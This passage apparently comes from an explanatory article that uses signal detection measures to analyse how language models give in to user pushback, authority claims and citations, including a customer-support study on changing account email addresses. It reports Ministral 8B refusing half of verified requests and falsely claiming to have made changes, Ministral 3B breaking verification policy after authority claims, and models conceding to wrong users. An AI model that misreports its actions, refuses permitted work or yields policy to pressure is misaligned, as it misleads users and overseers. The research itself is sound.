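| Ministral 3B | 62% / 88% | 0.84 | −0.72 | 74% / 86% | 0.43 | −0.85 |
| Ministral 8B | 66% / 88% | 0.75 | −0.78 | 81% / 91% | 0.44 | −1.08 |
| Ministral 14B | 75% / 90% | 0.62 | −0.97 | 78% / 86% | 0.32 | −0.93 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 82% / 92% | 0.48 | −1.15 | 97% / 93% | −0.45 | −1.66 |
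| Llama 3.3 70B | 97% / 99% | unreliable | unreliable | 96% / 98% | unreliable | unreliable |

Across all four kinds of pressure, the two GPT-6 models had a d′ between 1.5 and 1.8, while the Ministral models and DeepSeek stayed below 0.9. Llama conceded to almost everybody, so its d′ and c mean little. Llama changed only 4% of its correct answers when the user asked it to double-check, so the pressure caused nearly all of its concessions.

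Most of the models broke the rule. Five of the seven were more likely to concede when the user cited a textbook than when the user simply disagreed. The citation also made DeepSeek and all three Ministral models worse at telling users who were right from users who were wrong. More forceful wording had less effect, though it made Ministral 14B more likely to concede and the GPT-6 models less likely.

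The d′ values do not reliably rank the models, because each model was tested on its own set of right and wrong answers, and some sets may have been harder to judge.

### How reluctant should a model be?

The best threshold depends on how many of the users who insist are right. If both kinds of mistake are equally bad, Locke and Robinson's formula for it becomes

best c = ln(wrong users ÷ right users) / d′

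GPT-6 Luna has a d′ of 1.75 under authority claims. At that d′, the best c is 0 if half of these users are right and 0.79 if one in five is. Luna's actual c of 0.60 would be best if about 26% were right, and Ministral 8B's c of −0.78 would be best if about 64% were.

How often users are right when they insist that the model is wrong depends partly on how often it is wrong. Luna was wrong on 10% of the questions it answered consistently, and Ministral 8B was wrong on 50% of its own. If users challenged right and wrong answers equally often, both models would be conceding too readily, even if every user who challenged a wrong answer proposed the right one.

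Real users seem to challenge right answers nearly as often as wrong ones. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) examined conversation logs in which an assistant had taken a stance on something the user believed. When the assistant disagreed with the user, 24% of users pushed back if it was wrong and 19% if it was right. When it agreed, the figures were 12% and 7%. Pushback was 1.2 to 1.7 times as likely when the assistant was wrong, so it is weak evidence of a mistake. However, a language model judged which positions were correct, and its errors could hide part of the difference. When a second model judged a smaller sample of the disagreements, the pushback rates were 27% for wrong positions and 14% for right ones.

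### Where the rule fails

If users who are right are L times as likely to send a message as users who are wrong, the best criterion c falls by ln(L)/d′, where d′ is the model's sensitivity. The rule that c should stay the same is therefore correct only if both groups are equally likely to send the message.

The experiment met this condition for claims of expertise, because the script gave both groups the same lines. But the models could not know that. Outside the experiment, real specialists may be right more often than other people, but anybody trying to mislead the model can also claim to be a specialist. Which effect is larger depends on who uses the system.

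A small departure from the rule may therefore be reasonable. When users cited a textbook, Luna's c was 0.23 lower than when they simply disagreed. With a d′ of about 1.5, that adjustment is correct if users who are right are about 1.4 times as likely to cite a book as users who are wrong.

The textbooks also break the condition in another way, because right users cited real books, such as *Harrison's Principles of Internal Medicine*, while wrong users cited invented ones. A model that recognised the real titles could have used them to identify the right users, so its d′ should have risen, but in four models it fell. A belief that right users cite more books can justify a lower threshold for conceding, but not a worse ability to tell who is right. Perhaps these models rework the question less carefully once they see a reference.

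The experiment can't show whether a book's existence mattered, because the real books always accompanied right answers. *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias* (Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar, 2026) paired both true and false claims with both real and fabricated citations. When the claim was true, a fabricated citation raised the error rate of all seven models tested, by 3 to 22 percentage points. A real citation raised it in six of the seven, so a citation seems to disrupt judgement even when the source exists.

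### Changing the email address on an account

In a second study, Basta and colleagues had the same models work as customer-support agents. The agent could change an account's email address only if a system message reported that the user had passed verification. Users then applied similar pressure whether or not they had passed.

The rule fits this case better than the first case. The system message already determines what the agent should do, so a claim of expertise adds nothing, even if people who make such claims are usually honest.

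Five of the seven models each went through 960 conversations without valid verification and never broke the policy. They also acted on at least 98% of verified requests. Llama was one of the five, although it had abandoned nearly all of its correct answers under pressure. Ministral 3B broke the policy mostly after claims of authority, which succeeded 36% of the time in the scenarios it had handled correctly without pressure. Ministral 8B rarely made an unauthorised change, but it refused half of the verified requests. In a fifth of the conversations with verified users, it falsely reported making the change.

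Basta and colleagues conclude that giving in on answers and giving in on actions are distinct problems. But the two studies also differ in that only the second gave the model a reliable message showing who was right. In the first, the model had to work that out for itself. Llama may resist pressure whenever it has such a message, even when it is only answering a question. An experimenter could test this by putting the correct answers to the first study's questions in a system message.

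### An instruction to change only on evidence

Basta and colleagues also tried an instruction that told three of the models to treat insistence or claimed expertise as a reason to re-check an answer, but not as a reason to change it. The models were to change an answer only if a specific argument or fact held up. This is how Llama responded to claims of authority:

| Instruction | Concedes to wrong users | Concedes to right users | d′ | c |
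|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.23 | −2.00 |
| Don't simply agree with the user | 0.79 | 0.97 | 0.98 | −1.28 |
| Change only on evidence | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

With the evidence instruction, Llama's rate of accepting invalid corrections fell from 0.97 to 0.11, but Llama also went from accepting nearly every valid correction to rejecting most of them. z(H) is about −0.31 and z(F) about −1.24, so d′ is 0.93. This is 0.70 higher than with no instruction, but the starting value is unreliable because Llama was conceding to almost everybody. The short warning is a better baseline. From the warning to the evidence instruction, d′ hardly changed while c rose by about 2, so Llama became more reluctant to accept corrections in general but hardly better at telling valid ones from invalid ones.

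Llama became more discerning when users cited textbooks, with a d′ of 1.25 compared with 0.33 under the warning. The instruction made GPT-6 Luna more reluctant without improving its judgement and barely changed how often Ministral 3B conceded.

Reluctance can still be useful. The next table shows how often Llama would end up with the right answer after a claim of authority, assuming that it keeps its first answer whenever it doesn't concede:

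| Share of insisting users who are right | Never concede | No instruction | Warning | Evidence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90% | 12% | 29% | 84% |
| 30% | 70% | 31% | 44% | 74% |
| 50% | 50% | 51% | 59% | 64% |
| 80% | 20% | 79% | 81% | 48% |

The evidence instruction is the best of the four when between 22% and 54% of these users are right. Llama was wrong on 30% of the questions it answered consistently, so the instruction would help if users challenged its answers at random. If users challenged it mainly when they had spotted a mistake, the instruction would do more harm than good.

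### The cost to valid corrections

Other attempts to make models less compliant have had similar side effects. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, used d′ and c to study how 13 models refuse dangerous requests. Changing the system prompt mostly changed how willing the models were to refuse. It had a smaller and less consistent effect on how well they told dangerous requests from safe ones. Similarly, in Robinson and colleagues' agent tasks, a warning about manipulative advice reduced the benefit of helpful advice.

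*Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (Shapira, Cheng and Orgad, 2026) compared suggestions from users with suggestions from sources that the prompt described as trustworthy, such as an expert or a textbook. Half of the suggestions were correct. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of the users' suggestions and 27% of the trustworthy sources', while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Opus's lower rate with users doesn't by itself show better judgment, because Opus also rejected most suggestions from trustworthy sources. When told not to defer to users, models also deferred less to trustworthy sources, which the instructions hadn't mentioned. Across the frontier models, the two declines had a correlation of 0.87.

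Training can have the same effect even when the user supplies real evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to keep its correct answers under unsupported pressure. On a fact-checking task, the share of correct answers it abandoned fell by 33 percentage points. But when it started with a wrong answer and received a passage containing the evidence, it corrected itself 54 points less often. When trained on both kinds of case together, the model gave in to pressure 26 points less often on the same task and used evidence slightly more. Across four models and four sets of questions, the combined training improved both behaviours in nine of the 16 combinations.

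Models may also judge better if they have room to work through the question again. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, asked small open-weight models whether they were sure, without proposing another answer. When Qwen3-4B could write only 96 tokens (words or parts of words) in reply, it corrected 12% of its wrong answers and abandoned 8% of its right ones. With 1,024 tokens, it corrected 43% and abandoned 14%. By the formula above, d′ rises from about 0.2 to 0.9. The challenge lowered accuracy by 1.3 percentage points with short replies, which could be due to chance, and raised it by 5.7 points with long ones.
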